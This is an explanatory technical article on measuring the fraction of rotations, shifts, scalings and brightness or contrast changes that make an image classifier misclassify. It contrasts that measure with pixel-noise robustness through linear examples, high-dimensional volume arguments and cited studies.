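# Measuring the fraction of rotations, shifts, scalings and lighting changes that flip a neural network's output

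## What the violation fraction measures

The violation fraction of an image classifier, at a given image, is the share of allowed rotations, shifts, scalings or lighting changes for which the classifier gives the wrong class. It is a measure of robustness, which is how well a trained neural network keeps giving the correct answer when its input changes slightly. Most robustness research has studied small changes made to each pixel independently of its neighbours, but cameras tend to produce other kinds of change. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022), a paper on estimating failure rates by random sampling, gives the example of a car's camera that shakes on a bumpy road and produces rotated or blurred pictures.

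The same change can flip a network's output on one image but not on another. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) show two photographs of birds from the same test set. A well-trained network classifies both correctly when they are upright. When they are rotated, it labels the first an airplane, a cat or a dog, depending on the angle, but still labels the second a bird at all the same angles. The statement "this network tolerates rotation" is therefore too coarse to be true or false, and a useful measure has to start from the single image.

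### Definitions

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, represented as a list of $n$ pixel values, and returns $K$ scores, one for each class. The network's prediction is the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains 32 × 32 colour photographs, so $n$ is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072. Let $c$ be the correct label of $x$.

A semantic transformation $T(x;\theta)$ turns $x$ into a new image according to a few meaningful numbers $\theta$, such as an angle, a shift in pixels or a brightness offset. The parameter box $\Theta$ is the set of allowed settings, with one interval for each number. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, rotate by up to 30° either way and shift by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, which makes the box

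$$\Theta = [-30, 30] \times [-3, 3] \times [-3, 3].$$

It has three dimensions, however many pixels the image has. Some of its settings lead to a wrong answer, and together they form the violating set:

$$V(x) = \{\theta \in \Theta : \operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(T(x;\theta)) \neq c\}.$$

The violation fraction is the probability that a randomly drawn setting falls into that set:

$$v(x) = P(\theta \in V(x)).$$

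If every setting in the box is equally likely, $v(x)$ is the volume of $V(x)$ divided by the volume of $\Theta$. Under any other distribution, some settings count more than others, and "fraction" is shorthand for a probability.

### A rotation example

Suppose we vary only the rotation angle of one image, with all angles from −30° to 30° equally likely, and the network is right except between 12° and 15° and between 22° and 23°. Those two intervals form the violating set. They are 3° and 1° wide in a range 60° wide, so the violation fraction is $v = 4/60$, or 6.7%.

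The usual alternative to the violation fraction is a yes/no verdict on robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the standard definition for pixel changes, in which the network is robust at $x$ if every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ gets the same class as $x$. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies the same test to camera movements, for example whether the answer holds at every roll angle from 0° to 5°, and reports the percentage of robust cases. An image on which the network fails only in one narrow range of angles lowers that percentage as much as an image on which it fails at every angle.

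Another candidate is the smallest failing angle, 12° in the example. It is a distance to the nearest failure, and it carries no information about what lies beyond. Three invented classifiers, all facing the same image and the same range of angles, show how far the measures can come apart:

| Classifier | Angles with a wrong answer | Right at every angle? | Smallest failing angle | Violation fraction |
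|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12° to 15°, 22° to 23° | No | 12° | 6.7% |
| B | 12° to 30° | No | 12° | 30% |
| C | 2° to 2.1° | No | 2° | 0.17% |

A, B and C all get the same verdict. Ranking them by smallest failing angle ties A with B and puts C last, even though C fails far less often than the other two.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) make both complaints in general terms in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Once a counterexample exists, a yes/no method gives no further information about how robust the network is, and the size of the smallest damaging change is little guide to how common damaging changes are. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train a perfectly robust one, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. To make that decision, it is useful to know whether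 the probability of failure is below some acceptable level, called the tolerance. On this image, classifier A passes at a tolerance of 10% but fails at 5%, while B fails at both.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) sorts robustness questions into four kinds: whether a failure exists, how large a safe radius is, which change raises the network's loss (its training error) the most, and how probable a failure is. Zhao assigns the first three mainly to security. That seems right, because an attacker who can choose the angle will choose a harmful one, such as 13°, even if 93.3% of angles are harmless. The violation fraction assumes that circumstances, not an attacker, determine the setting.

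Where that holds, worst-case scores can mislead. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans with random noise in them. Worst-case training might make it immune to noise on 80% of scans but leave it often wrong on the rest. If it is wrong half the time on those, it misdiagnoses 10% of all noisy scans. A network that withstands 95% of random noise overall misdiagnoses only 5%, even if hardly any scan is immune to all noise.

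The two approaches nearly agree when $v(x) = 0$. If no setting in the box fails, then $v(x) = 0$, but the converse needs a condition. Suppose the scores vary continuously with $\theta$ and all settings are equally likely. Then any setting at which a wrong class strictly beats $c$ has a neighbourhood of positive volume in which the settings also fail, so if $v(x) = 0$, the only possible failures are exact ties. A rotation routine that copies the nearest pixel makes the image jump as the angle changes, so an isolated angle can fail without adding to $v(x)$.

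### Correct label or the network's own answer

The definition above compares the network's answer on the transformed image with the correct label $c$. Much of the literature compares it with the network's answer on the untransformed image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separated the options and named them. Writing $x'$ for the changed image:

- *Prediction change*: the answer on $x'$ differs from the answer on $x$.
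- *Corrupted instance*: the answer on $x'$ differs from the correct label of $x$.
- *Error region*: the answer on $x'$ differs from the correct label of $x'$.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region definition because only it guarantees that the network is wrong. Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out that it is hard to measure in practice, because people label photographs but not their endless rotated copies. They use the corrupted instance definition instead, which matches the definition of $V(x)$ here.

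The choice matters most for images that the network gets wrong to begin with. Suppose it labels a photograph of a cat "dog" at every angle from −30° to 30°. The violation fraction is 0% if violations are changes in prediction and 100% if they are incorrect predictions. Wang, Webb and Rainforth object to prediction change because a trivial network that always makes the same incorrect prediction passes the test. If the network instead calls the upright cat a dog but recognises it as a cat beyond 20°, prediction change counts the correct answers as violations.

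If the network classifies the untransformed image correctly, prediction change and corrupted instance give the same number, because the network's output on $x$ is $c$. All three definitions agree if, in addition, no allowed transformation changes what the picture shows. Diochnos and colleagues call these two conditions initial correctness and truth proximity. Truth proximity restricts the parameter box. For an image of a 6, for example, the box can't include a half-turn, which would make it a 9.

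Prediction change has the practical advantage of needing no labels, so an engineer can apply it to images straight from a camera. Perhaps for this reason, some papers use both conventions. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend define robustness by the true class, but their algorithm checks whether the transformation changes the network's original prediction.

### One integral, two distributions

Webb and colleagues gave the measure its general form. It takes a network, a property function and an input model. The property function $s$ assigns a number to each input, and the input violates the property when that number is zero or more. For a classifier the natural choice is the lead of the strongest rival over class $c$,

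$$s(x') = \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x') - f_c(x'),$$

so that a negative value means a correct answer and a tie counts as a violation. (Their own $c$ is the network's answer on the original image, so they measure prediction change.) The input model $p$ is a probability distribution over inputs. The measure is the probability that an input drawn from $p$ violates the property:

$$\mathcal{I}[p, s] = P_{X \sim p}(s(X) \geq 0) = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x') \geq 0\}\, p(x')\, dx'.$$

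The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral gives the total probability of the inputs that meet the condition. The integral is not limited to images, and Webb and colleagues also apply it to a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions, where the inputs are positions and speeds. For very small probabilities, they estimate the integral by multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones.

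What the number means depends on $p$. One input model that they propose is uniform over all images within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel value, those images fill the pixel box

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \leq \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}.$$

A draw from this model changes each pixel value by an independent random amount. The integral is then the older measure, the fraction of the pixel box that violating images occupy.

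The violation fraction comes from a different $p$. Draw a setting $\theta$ from the parameter box, apply the transformation, and let $p$ be the distribution of the images that come out. If $q(\theta)$ is the density of the settings, the probability of a violation becomes

$$\int_\Theta \mathbf{1}\{s(T(x;\theta)) \geq 0\}\, q(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

which is $v(x)$, with ties counted as violations. The integral now runs over one, two or three numbers where it ran over thousands. There is a small technical point in the switch. The rotated copies of an image form a curve in the space of all images, and a curve has no volume there, so $p$ has no ordinary density $p(x')$. The probability is well defined all the same, and integrating over $\theta$ avoids the difficulty.

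We can also treat the pixel box as a parameter box because, as Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend observe, adding a small amount to each pixel is a special case of a parameterized transformation. Let $\theta$ be the list of all $n$ additions, let $T(x;\theta) = x + \theta$, and let each addition range over $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this box has 3,072 dimensions. The two measures are therefore formally the same, but they differ in the number of parameters and in what the parameters do to the picture. The number of parameters alone greatly affects how volume behaves.

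The fraction of transformations that flip a network's output does not determine the fraction of the pixel box that does so, or vice versa. The pixel box contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$. Changing the brightness adds the same offset $b$ to every pixel value. As long as $b$ stays within $\pm\epsilon$ and no pixel reaches the limit of pure black or white, the brightened and darkened copies lie on a straight line between opposite corners of the box. A line has no volume in a box of thousands of dimensions, so a network could fail at half of the brightness settings while the violating images around that line fill almost none of the box. Rotated images usually lie outside the box, because turning a picture by a few degrees can replace a dark pixel with a bright one at an edge.

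### Names for the quantity

Researchers arrived at this quantity from two sides. Some were measuring how image networks react to shifts, others were looking for something more forgiving than formal proof, and the names multiplied accordingly:

- *P(Top-1 change)*, in Azulay and Weiss (2018), *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, is the probability that a one-pixel change, not searched for but fixed in advance, alters the top class of a randomly chosen image.
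- *Classification consistency*, in Zhang (2019), *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, is how often two random shifts of the same image get the same class.
- *Consistency*, in Shifman and Weiss (2024), *Lost in Translation*, is how often a randomly shifted image gets the same class as the unshifted one.
- *Neighbour accuracy*, in Zhong and colleagues, is the percentage of sampled rotated and shifted copies of one image, the original included, that get the correct label.
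- *Statistical robustness* is the name that Wang, Webb and Rainforth use for Webb's integral; their *total* version averages over images and compares with the correct label.
- *Probabilistic robustness*, the prevailing name today, is the probability of a correct or unchanged answer, in other words $1 - v$ up to the choice of comparison.

A published figure for "probabilistic robustness" is more likely to describe random pixel changes than a range of rotation angles. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, defines the term for random changes within a fixed distance of $x$ and identifies their distribution with Webb's input model. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of definition and proves that a network's worst-case score never exceeds its probabilistic one. Of the fifteen entries in Zhao's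 table of evaluation methods published from 2019 to 2024, twelve perturb pixels with noise, one perturbs text, and two use semantic transformations.

Most of these quantities convert into $v$ by subtraction or by averaging over images, but Zhang's classification consistency does not. If a share $q_k$ of the settings leads to class $k$, two independently drawn settings give the same class with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$. In the rotation example, with the same wrong class in both strips, the consistency is $0.933^2 + 0.067^2$, or about 88%, although 93.3% of the answers are correct. A network with the two classes swapped would be wrong at 93.3% of the angles and have the same consistency.

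## Why a few parameters behave differently from thousands of pixels

A network's failures can make up a negligible share of the pixel box even when a small change to the image is enough to cause one. Random sampling then finds no failures, a slight change in the box's width changes the share enormously, and most images in the box contain grainy noise that no camera rotation or lighting change would produce. To see which of these problems disappear when the box has only a few dimensions, we can follow one simple classifier as the number of dimensions grows.

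### A linear example

Suppose the correct class leads its strongest rival by a margin that falls in a straight line as $d$ parameters increase:

$$\text{margin}(\theta) = m - (\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_d).$$

The parameters $\theta_i$ are independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and the classifier fails when their sum reaches $m$. The largest possible sum is $d$. If $m$ is half of that, $d/2$, then moving every parameter to $1/2$ is just enough to cause a failure, and no setting with all parameters strictly between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ fails. The minimum change an attacker needs is therefore exactly half of the allowed change, whether there are three parameters or three thousand. By the worst-case measure, the classifier is equally robust for every $d$.

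The violation fraction is 25% for $d = 1$ and 12.5% for $d = 2$. For $d = 1$, the classifier fails when $\theta_1 \geq 1/2$, which is a quarter of the interval. For $d = 2$, the failing settings form a triangle of area 1/2 in one corner of a square of area 4.

For more parameters it helps to measure from the harmful end of each interval. Let $u_i = (1 - \theta_i)/2$, which is uniform on $[0, 1]$. The classifier now fails when $u_1 + \dots + u_d \leq d/4$. For $d = 3$ this region is a corner pyramid with three edges of length 3/4, and its volume is $(3/4)^3/6$, or 7.0%. From $d = 5$ on, the corner pyramid sticks out of the unit cube, and we have to subtract the protruding parts:

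$$v_d = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor d/4 \rfloor} (-1)^k \binom{d}{k} \left(\frac{d}{4} - k\right)^d.$$

For $d = 8$ the result is $(2^8 - 8)/8! = 248/40{,}320$, or 0.6%.

At $d = 3{,}072$, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, a bound is more convenient than the exact sum. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its mean. For $d$ quantities with mean zero, each confined to an interval of width 2, the probability that the sum reaches $t$ is at most $\exp(-2t^2/4d)$. Putting in $t = d/2$ gives

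$$v_d \leq \exp(-d/8),$$

which for 3,072 parameters is $\exp(-384)$, less than $10^{-166}$. The bound is generous. At $d = 8$ it allows 37%, where the true figure is 0.6%. A sharper version that uses the exact shape of the uniform distribution has an exponent of about $-0.409d$ and puts the fraction for 3,072 parameters below $10^{-545}$.

| Parameters $d$ | Violation fraction | Margin $m$, in standard deviations of the sum |
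|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 7.0% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.6% | 2.4 |
| 3,072 | below $10^{-166}$ | 48 |

The last column shows why. The largest possible sum grows in proportion to $d$, but increases and decreases mostly cancel in a random draw, so the typical sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Each parameter has variance 1/3, so the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{d/3}$. With 3,072 parameters, the sum is typically about 32 above or below zero, far short of the 1,536 at which the classifier fails.

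The example simplifies by assuming that the parameters are independent, the margin is exactly linear, and every parameter has the same weight. Unequal weights can remove the effect completely. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) point out that if a linear classifier uses only one pixel, the problem is effectively one-dimensional. In our example, the fraction would then be 25% for any number of pixels.

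The choice of $m$ matters just as much. We let the margin grow with $d$ to compare boxes at equal worst-case robustness. If $m$ stays at 1/2 while we add parameters, the fraction rises from 25% at $d = 1$ to 28.1% at $d = 2$ and 31.8% at $d = 3$. Adding parameters widens the gap between the worst case and the typical case, but it doesn't by itself make failures rarer.

### Random noise and worst-case noise in real networks

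Several groups have found that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave like linear classifiers in this respect. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the smallest change that flips a network's answer with the change needed along a random direction in pixel space. For a linear classifier, the random change must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. They proved that a similar rule holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, is flat enough near the image.

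For the large photographs in the ImageNet collection, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400. Fawzi and colleagues show a photograph of a cauliflower that a network mistakes for an artichoke after a worst-case change too small to see. Random noise can cause the same mistake, but only when it is plainly visible. They also tested an intermediate case, in which an attacker searches for the worst change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions ($m$ no longer denotes a margin). Theory predicts that this change must be larger than the unrestricted worst-case change by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$. Across four networks, with $m$ as small as a hundredth of $d$, the average measured factor was always within 10% of the prediction.

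Franceschi and colleagues extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including uniform noise in a pixel box. There the factor depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights $w$ over the pixels. Up to constants that depend on the chosen failure probability, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

This equals $\sqrt{d}$ for equal weights and 1 when all the weight is on one pixel. For weights in a random direction it is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the linear example is not unusual.

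In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied what a model's failure rate in noise implies about the distance to its nearest error. They used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent bell-curve amount to each pixel value. If a linear model fails on 1% of copies with noise of standard deviation 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, whatever the dimension. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the clean image in three dimensions and 5.54 in 3,072. The nearest error is therefore a little farther away than a typical noisy copy in three dimensions, but more than 20 times closer in the 3,072-dimensional pixel case.

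Ford and colleagues then tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that the results for most test images were close to the linear prediction. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The linear model predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But when they let the search end in any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error was a poor predictor of the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

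A lemma in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) expresses the geometry compactly. Cut a ball with a plane so that the smaller piece holds a share $\rho$ of the volume. In high dimensions the distance from the centre to the plane is approximately

$$\frac{\text{radius}}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $\rho = 1\%$ and 3,072 dimensions, the plane passes at 4% of the radius. In three dimensions the exact figure is 88%. A plane halfway out therefore cuts off a substantial piece of an ordinary ball and almost nothing of a high-dimensional one. The same work describes this as a blessing. In the setting that it analyses, a network can meet any positive tolerance for random pixel changes at a cost in ordinary accuracy that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a user who wants a demanding test, the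 same result is a warning, since a tolerance of 1% over the pixel box asks for less and less as images get larger.

Researchers disagree about whether high dimension also explains why failures lie so close to real images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) summarises theorems showing that when points are spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, and a classifier divides that space into a few classes of non-negligible size, most points lie near another class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says this is unlikely to explain practical failures by itself. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Attacks got easier as resolution rose. For one network built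 on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images fell about tenfold.

They also found that the images of one class fill a share of pixel space that shrinks exponentially with dimension, which contradicts the even spread that the theorems assume. With realistic numbers, one well-known lower bound on the probability of a nearby failure was negative and therefore uninformative. The cause is therefore still unknown. The calculation for a pixel box doesn't depend on the cause, because the noise in the box is uniform by definition. It assumes a nearby, fairly flat boundary and computes the small share of the box that lies beyond it.

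### What the pixel share can still measure

These results also suggest that, for pixels, it is better to choose a small failure share and find how wide the box must be to reach it than to measure the share that fails in a fixed box. In the linear example with 3,072 parameters, 1% of settings fail once each parameter ranges over about ±20.6 instead of ±1. Doubling the margin doubles this width, so the width grows in proportion to the distance to the nearest failure, even though the share at ±1 is too small to distinguish from zero.

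Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) did something similar in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. They call the fraction of images within a given distance that fail the "adversarial density", and define "adversarial hardness" as the largest distance at which this density stays below a chosen small level. They were surprised to find that hardness correlated strongly with the distances at which standard attacks succeeded. A nearly flat boundary would produce that correlation.

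The failing share and the distance to the nearest failure can still give conflicting results, as they did for the three invented classifiers earlier. Baluta and colleagues note that the share is the right quantity for a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. The vote depends on the most common answer, not on how close the nearest failure is.

### Whether sampling can find the failures

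If a fraction $v$ of settings fails, the chance that $N$ independent draws include at least one failure is $1 - (1-v)^N$. With 100 draws, the chance is 99.9% for the three-parameter version of the linear classifier and 46% for the eight-parameter version. For 3,072 parameters it is below $10^{-164}$, so no feasible number of draws is likely to find a failure.

Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting to estimate failure probabilities far too small for plain sampling to detect, but the method still needs a lower limit. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they set it at $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$, and treated anything smaller as zero. By that rule, the 3,072-parameter classifier counts as having no failures, even though changing each pixel by half the allowed amount makes it fail.

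Failures are much easier to find when a few meaningful parameters vary than when thousands of pixels do. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. A standard CIFAR-10 network classified 92.6% of the original test images correctly. When they drew ten random settings per image and kept the most damaging one, accuracy fell to 20.1%. They also searched the range almost exhaustively, using 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. Accuracy on the worst of these was 2.8%. A similar search over pixels, with just two values per colour channel of each pixel, would need $2^{3072}$ combinations per image, or nearly $10^{925}$.

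Attackers usually find harmful pixel changes by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's loss rises fastest, but this method did badly on rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues gave it 200 steps to find a harmful combination, and accuracy fell only to 62.7%, so it missed most of the failures that ten random draws found. When they plotted the loss over the parameter box, it had many low peaks where the method can get stuck. The failing angles for a single image often formed several separate intervals, like the two strips in the earlier rotation example. Random draws therefore work better than gradients for rotations and shifts, although they rarely find harmful changes in the pixel box.

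### What happens when the range changes

Nobody knows the exact limits of the changes that a camera will encounter, so a useful measure shouldn't be very sensitive to them. Suppose we widen every interval by 10%, so that rotations up to 30° become rotations up to 33° and shifts up to 3 pixels become shifts up to 3.3. The volume of a box with three parameters then grows by a factor of $1.1^3 = 1.33$. If the violating set stays the same and filled 8% of the old box, it fills 6% of the new one.

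Widening every side of a 3,072-dimensional pixel box by 10% multiplies its volume by $1.1^{3072}$, or about $10^{127}$. If the violating set stays the same, its share of the box shrinks by that factor. Yet the change is invisible. It could be an increase from 8 brightness levels per pixel to 8.8, on the usual scale of 256.

In practice, a larger box usually also contains new failures. The linear classifier is an example, because its failures continue without limit beyond the boundary. With intervals of ±1.1 and the margin unchanged, the fraction rises from 7.0% to 9.1% for three parameters, and by a factor of about $10^{102}$ for 3,072. So the pixel fraction can fall by more than a hundred orders of magnitude or rise by about as many, depending on what the added layer contains, while the three-parameter fraction changes by a quarter or a third.

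Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies near its surface, so the outer layer added by widening the box dominates. An inner box with 90% of the width holds 73% of the volume in three dimensions, but less than $10^{-140}$ of it in 3,072. The share of a pixel box that flips the output therefore depends almost entirely on images in which at least one pixel, and usually hundreds, has changed by almost the maximum.

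### Noisy images and recognisable ones

A random point in the pixel box looks like the original picture with fine grain added. Each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, so the changes almost never form a shadow, a highlight or a displaced edge. If each pixel value may change by up to $\epsilon$, the average change over a 3,072-value image has a standard deviation of only $\epsilon/96$. Nearly all draws are also about the same Euclidean distance from the original, roughly $32\epsilon$, varying by less than 1% from one draw to the next.

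Similar noise arises in practice, for example when software rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Every value then acquires a small error within fixed limits, and Franceschi and colleagues' analysis predicts that networks tolerate this well. But a box meant to represent all small changes to an image consists almost entirely of this kind of noise.

Transformed images differ in both respects. A photograph rotated by 10° still shows the same object with the same smooth surfaces and sharp outlines, even though it usually lies outside the pixel box. Engstrom and colleagues criticize pixel distance more generally because two images that look alike can be far apart, even though a small distance does imply that they look alike.

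Having few parameters makes the violation fraction easy to measure and fairly stable, but the fraction is worth measuring only because the parameters represent changes that matter. If three parameters instead set the strengths of three fixed patterns of random noise, then by Fawzi and colleagues' rule, even the worst combination of the patterns would have to be about $\sqrt{3072/3} = 32$ times as large as the smallest pixel change that makes the network fail. At small strengths, the violation fraction would be zero.

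### Why neither fraction bounds the other

We can use the linear classifier to quantify the earlier brightness example by letting each $\theta_i$ be the change to one pixel value, in units of $\epsilon$. The classifier weights all pixels equally, so it responds only to the overall brightness of the image. If we brighten or darken the whole image by a single random offset of up to $\epsilon$, every $\theta_i$ takes the same value and the classifier fails at 25% of the settings, but if we change the pixels independently, it fails in less than $10^{-166}$ of the box.

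The opposite case is just as easy to build. We divide the 3,072 pixel values into 1,536 pairs and define a classifier that fails when the squared difference between the two changes in a pair, averaged over all pairs, exceeds $\epsilon^2/3$. Independent noise produces an average near $2\epsilon^2/3$, and by Hoeffding's inequality the classifier fails on all but a billionth of the pixel box. A uniform change in brightness produces no differences, so the violation fraction for brightness is zero.

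Both examples work because the rotated, brightened and darkened copies of an image occupy no volume in pixel space. The same is true for any transformation with $k$ parameters applied to an image with $n$ pixel values, if $k < n$ and a small change in the parameters moves the image by at most $L$ times that change, for some fixed $L$. Rotation with smooth interpolation between pixels meets this condition.

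1. Divide the parameter box into small cells of side $h$. Their number is proportional to $1/h^k$.
2. All the images from one cell fit into a ball in pixel space with a radius proportional to $Lh$. The volume of that ball is proportional to $h^n$.
3. The balls together cover every transformed image, and their total volume is at most proportional to $h^{n-k}$.

As $h$ shrinks to zero, $h^{n-k}$ does too, so the set of transformed images has zero volume. If the transformation copies the nearest pixel instead of interpolating, it can produce only finitely many images, which also have zero volume.

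We could therefore change a classifier's answer on every transformed image without altering its pixel share, or change its answer everywhere else without altering the violation fraction. A real network's scores are continuous, so it can't switch its answer only on an infinitely thin surface, but it can do so in a thin layer around one. Continuity also guarantees that a clear failure has failing neighbours, but these may fill almost none of the pixel box. Even a box of failures half as wide as the whole pixel box in every dimension holds only $2^{-3072}$ of the volume, around $10^{-925}$.

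Webb and colleagues note that failures may lie in a set of inputs that has zero probability under the input distribution. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained against worst-case pixel changes were no more robust to rotations and shifts.

### What low dimension does not cure

The violation fraction still depends on a distribution that somebody has to choose. In the one-parameter example, replacing the uniform distribution with a triangular one that peaks at zero lowers the fraction from 25% to 12.5%. Wang, Webb and Rainforth use the distribution to specify which changes a network should withstand, since an accurate model of future changes is rarely available.

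Failures can also be rare when only a few parameters vary. Webb and colleagues studied a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties, but for eight of those 172, ten billion random draws per property found no violation. Failures can therefore exist in any number of dimensions even when their fraction is low or a sample contains none.

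The number of parameters grows as we add transformations. Rotation and two shifts make three, and scale, brightness and contrast bring the total to six. On a fixed network, the extra parameters tend to cause more failures. Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network was right on 88.5% of randomly shifted images and 75.4% of randomly rotated ones, but on only 60.9% of images that were both shifted and rotated. Even with six parameters, a 10% error in every range changes the volume by a factor of only 1.8.

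The same problems soon return as models gain parameters. For example, one might imitate uneven lighting by dividing an image into an 8 × 8 grid and giving each square an independent brightness. That makes 64 parameters, each with a clear meaning. Widening their ranges by 10% multiplies the volume of the box by 446. The linear classifier, with its margin again at half the largest shift, has a violation fraction below $10^{-11}$. A model in which neighbouring squares brighten and darken together would avoid much of this because it has fewer independent parameters.

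## Choosing the transformation, its range and its probability distribution

The violation fraction depends not only on the network but also on the exact transformation $T$, the parameter box $\Theta$ and the density $q$ of the settings. Two people testing "rotation by up to 30°" on the same network and photograph can get different fractions because their software fills the corners left empty by the rotation differently, or because they sample the angles from different distributions.

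### Formulas for position and colour

Let $(u, v)$ be a pixel's position, measured from the centre of the image. Software usually works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it computes the place in the old image from which the value should come, because moving the old pixels forwards would leave gaps. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, a paper on proving that networks withstand geometric changes, list these backward maps:

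$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{rotation by } \varphi: &\quad (u, v) \mapsto (u\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi,\; -u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi) \\
\text{shift by } (a, b): &\quad (u, v) \mapsto (u - a,\; v - b) \\
\text{scaling by } s: &\quad (u, v) \mapsto (u/s,\; v/s)
\end{aligned}
$$

Brightness and contrast leave every pixel where it is and change its value $x_i$. In Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, a paper on bounding failure probabilities by sampling, the definitions are one addition and one multiplication:

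$$
\text{brightness: } x_i \mapsto x_i + \beta, \qquad \text{contrast: } x_i \mapsto \alpha x_i.
$$

Multiplying by $\alpha = 0.7$ also darkens the picture, since every value moves towards black. Some software instead scales the values around the image's average, which keeps the overall brightness the same. Both operations are called "contrast", and a network can be more robust to one than the other.

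### Interpolation and clipping

The backward maps rarely land exactly on a pixel. Bilinear interpolation, the usual solution, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If $p_{k,l}$ is the value of the old image in row $k$ and column $l$, the value at an arbitrary point $(r, t)$ is

$$
I(r, t) = \sum_{k,l} p_{k,l}\, \max(0, 1 - |r - k|)\, \max(0, 1 - |t - l|).
$$

At row 10.3 and column 20.6, for example, the pixel in row 10, column 21 gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The other three pixels surrounding the point get 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, and all other pixels get zero. Unlike copying the nearest pixel, this weighting makes the image vary continuously with the angle.

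Averaging also blurs the image slightly, even when the rotation is only 1°, whereas a rotation of 0° leaves it unchanged. Some of the apparent sensitivity to rotation may therefore be sensitivity to blur.

Brightness and contrast raise a different problem, because they can push values outside the valid range. If 0 is black and 1 is white, a pixel at 0.9 that gains 0.3 ends up at 1.2. Software then clips the result to the nearest valid value:

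$$
x_i \mapsto \min(\max(\alpha x_i + \beta,\, 0),\, 1).
$$

Clipping destroys information, since all pixels that reach 1 become the same white, and no later darkening can separate them again.

### The order of operations

Multiplying by $\alpha$ before adding $\beta$ gives $\alpha x + \beta$, as in the clipping formula, while adding $\beta$ first gives $\alpha(x + \beta) = \alpha x + \alpha\beta$. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend describe adding the brightness offset before multiplying, but in their printed formula the multiplication comes first.

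Suppose that we multiply each pixel by $\alpha$ and add $\beta$, where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0.7 and 1.3 and $\beta$ is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, and that a network fails whenever the constant term in the result exceeds 0.3. If we multiply first, the constant term is $\beta$, which never exceeds 0.3, so the violation fraction is zero. If we add first, the constant term is $\alpha\beta$, which can reach 0.39, and the violation fraction is 3.1%. Clipping between the two steps can also change the result. A pixel at 0.9 that we brighten by 0.3 and then multiply by 0.7 ends at 0.84 if we clip only at the end, but at 0.70 if we also clip in between.

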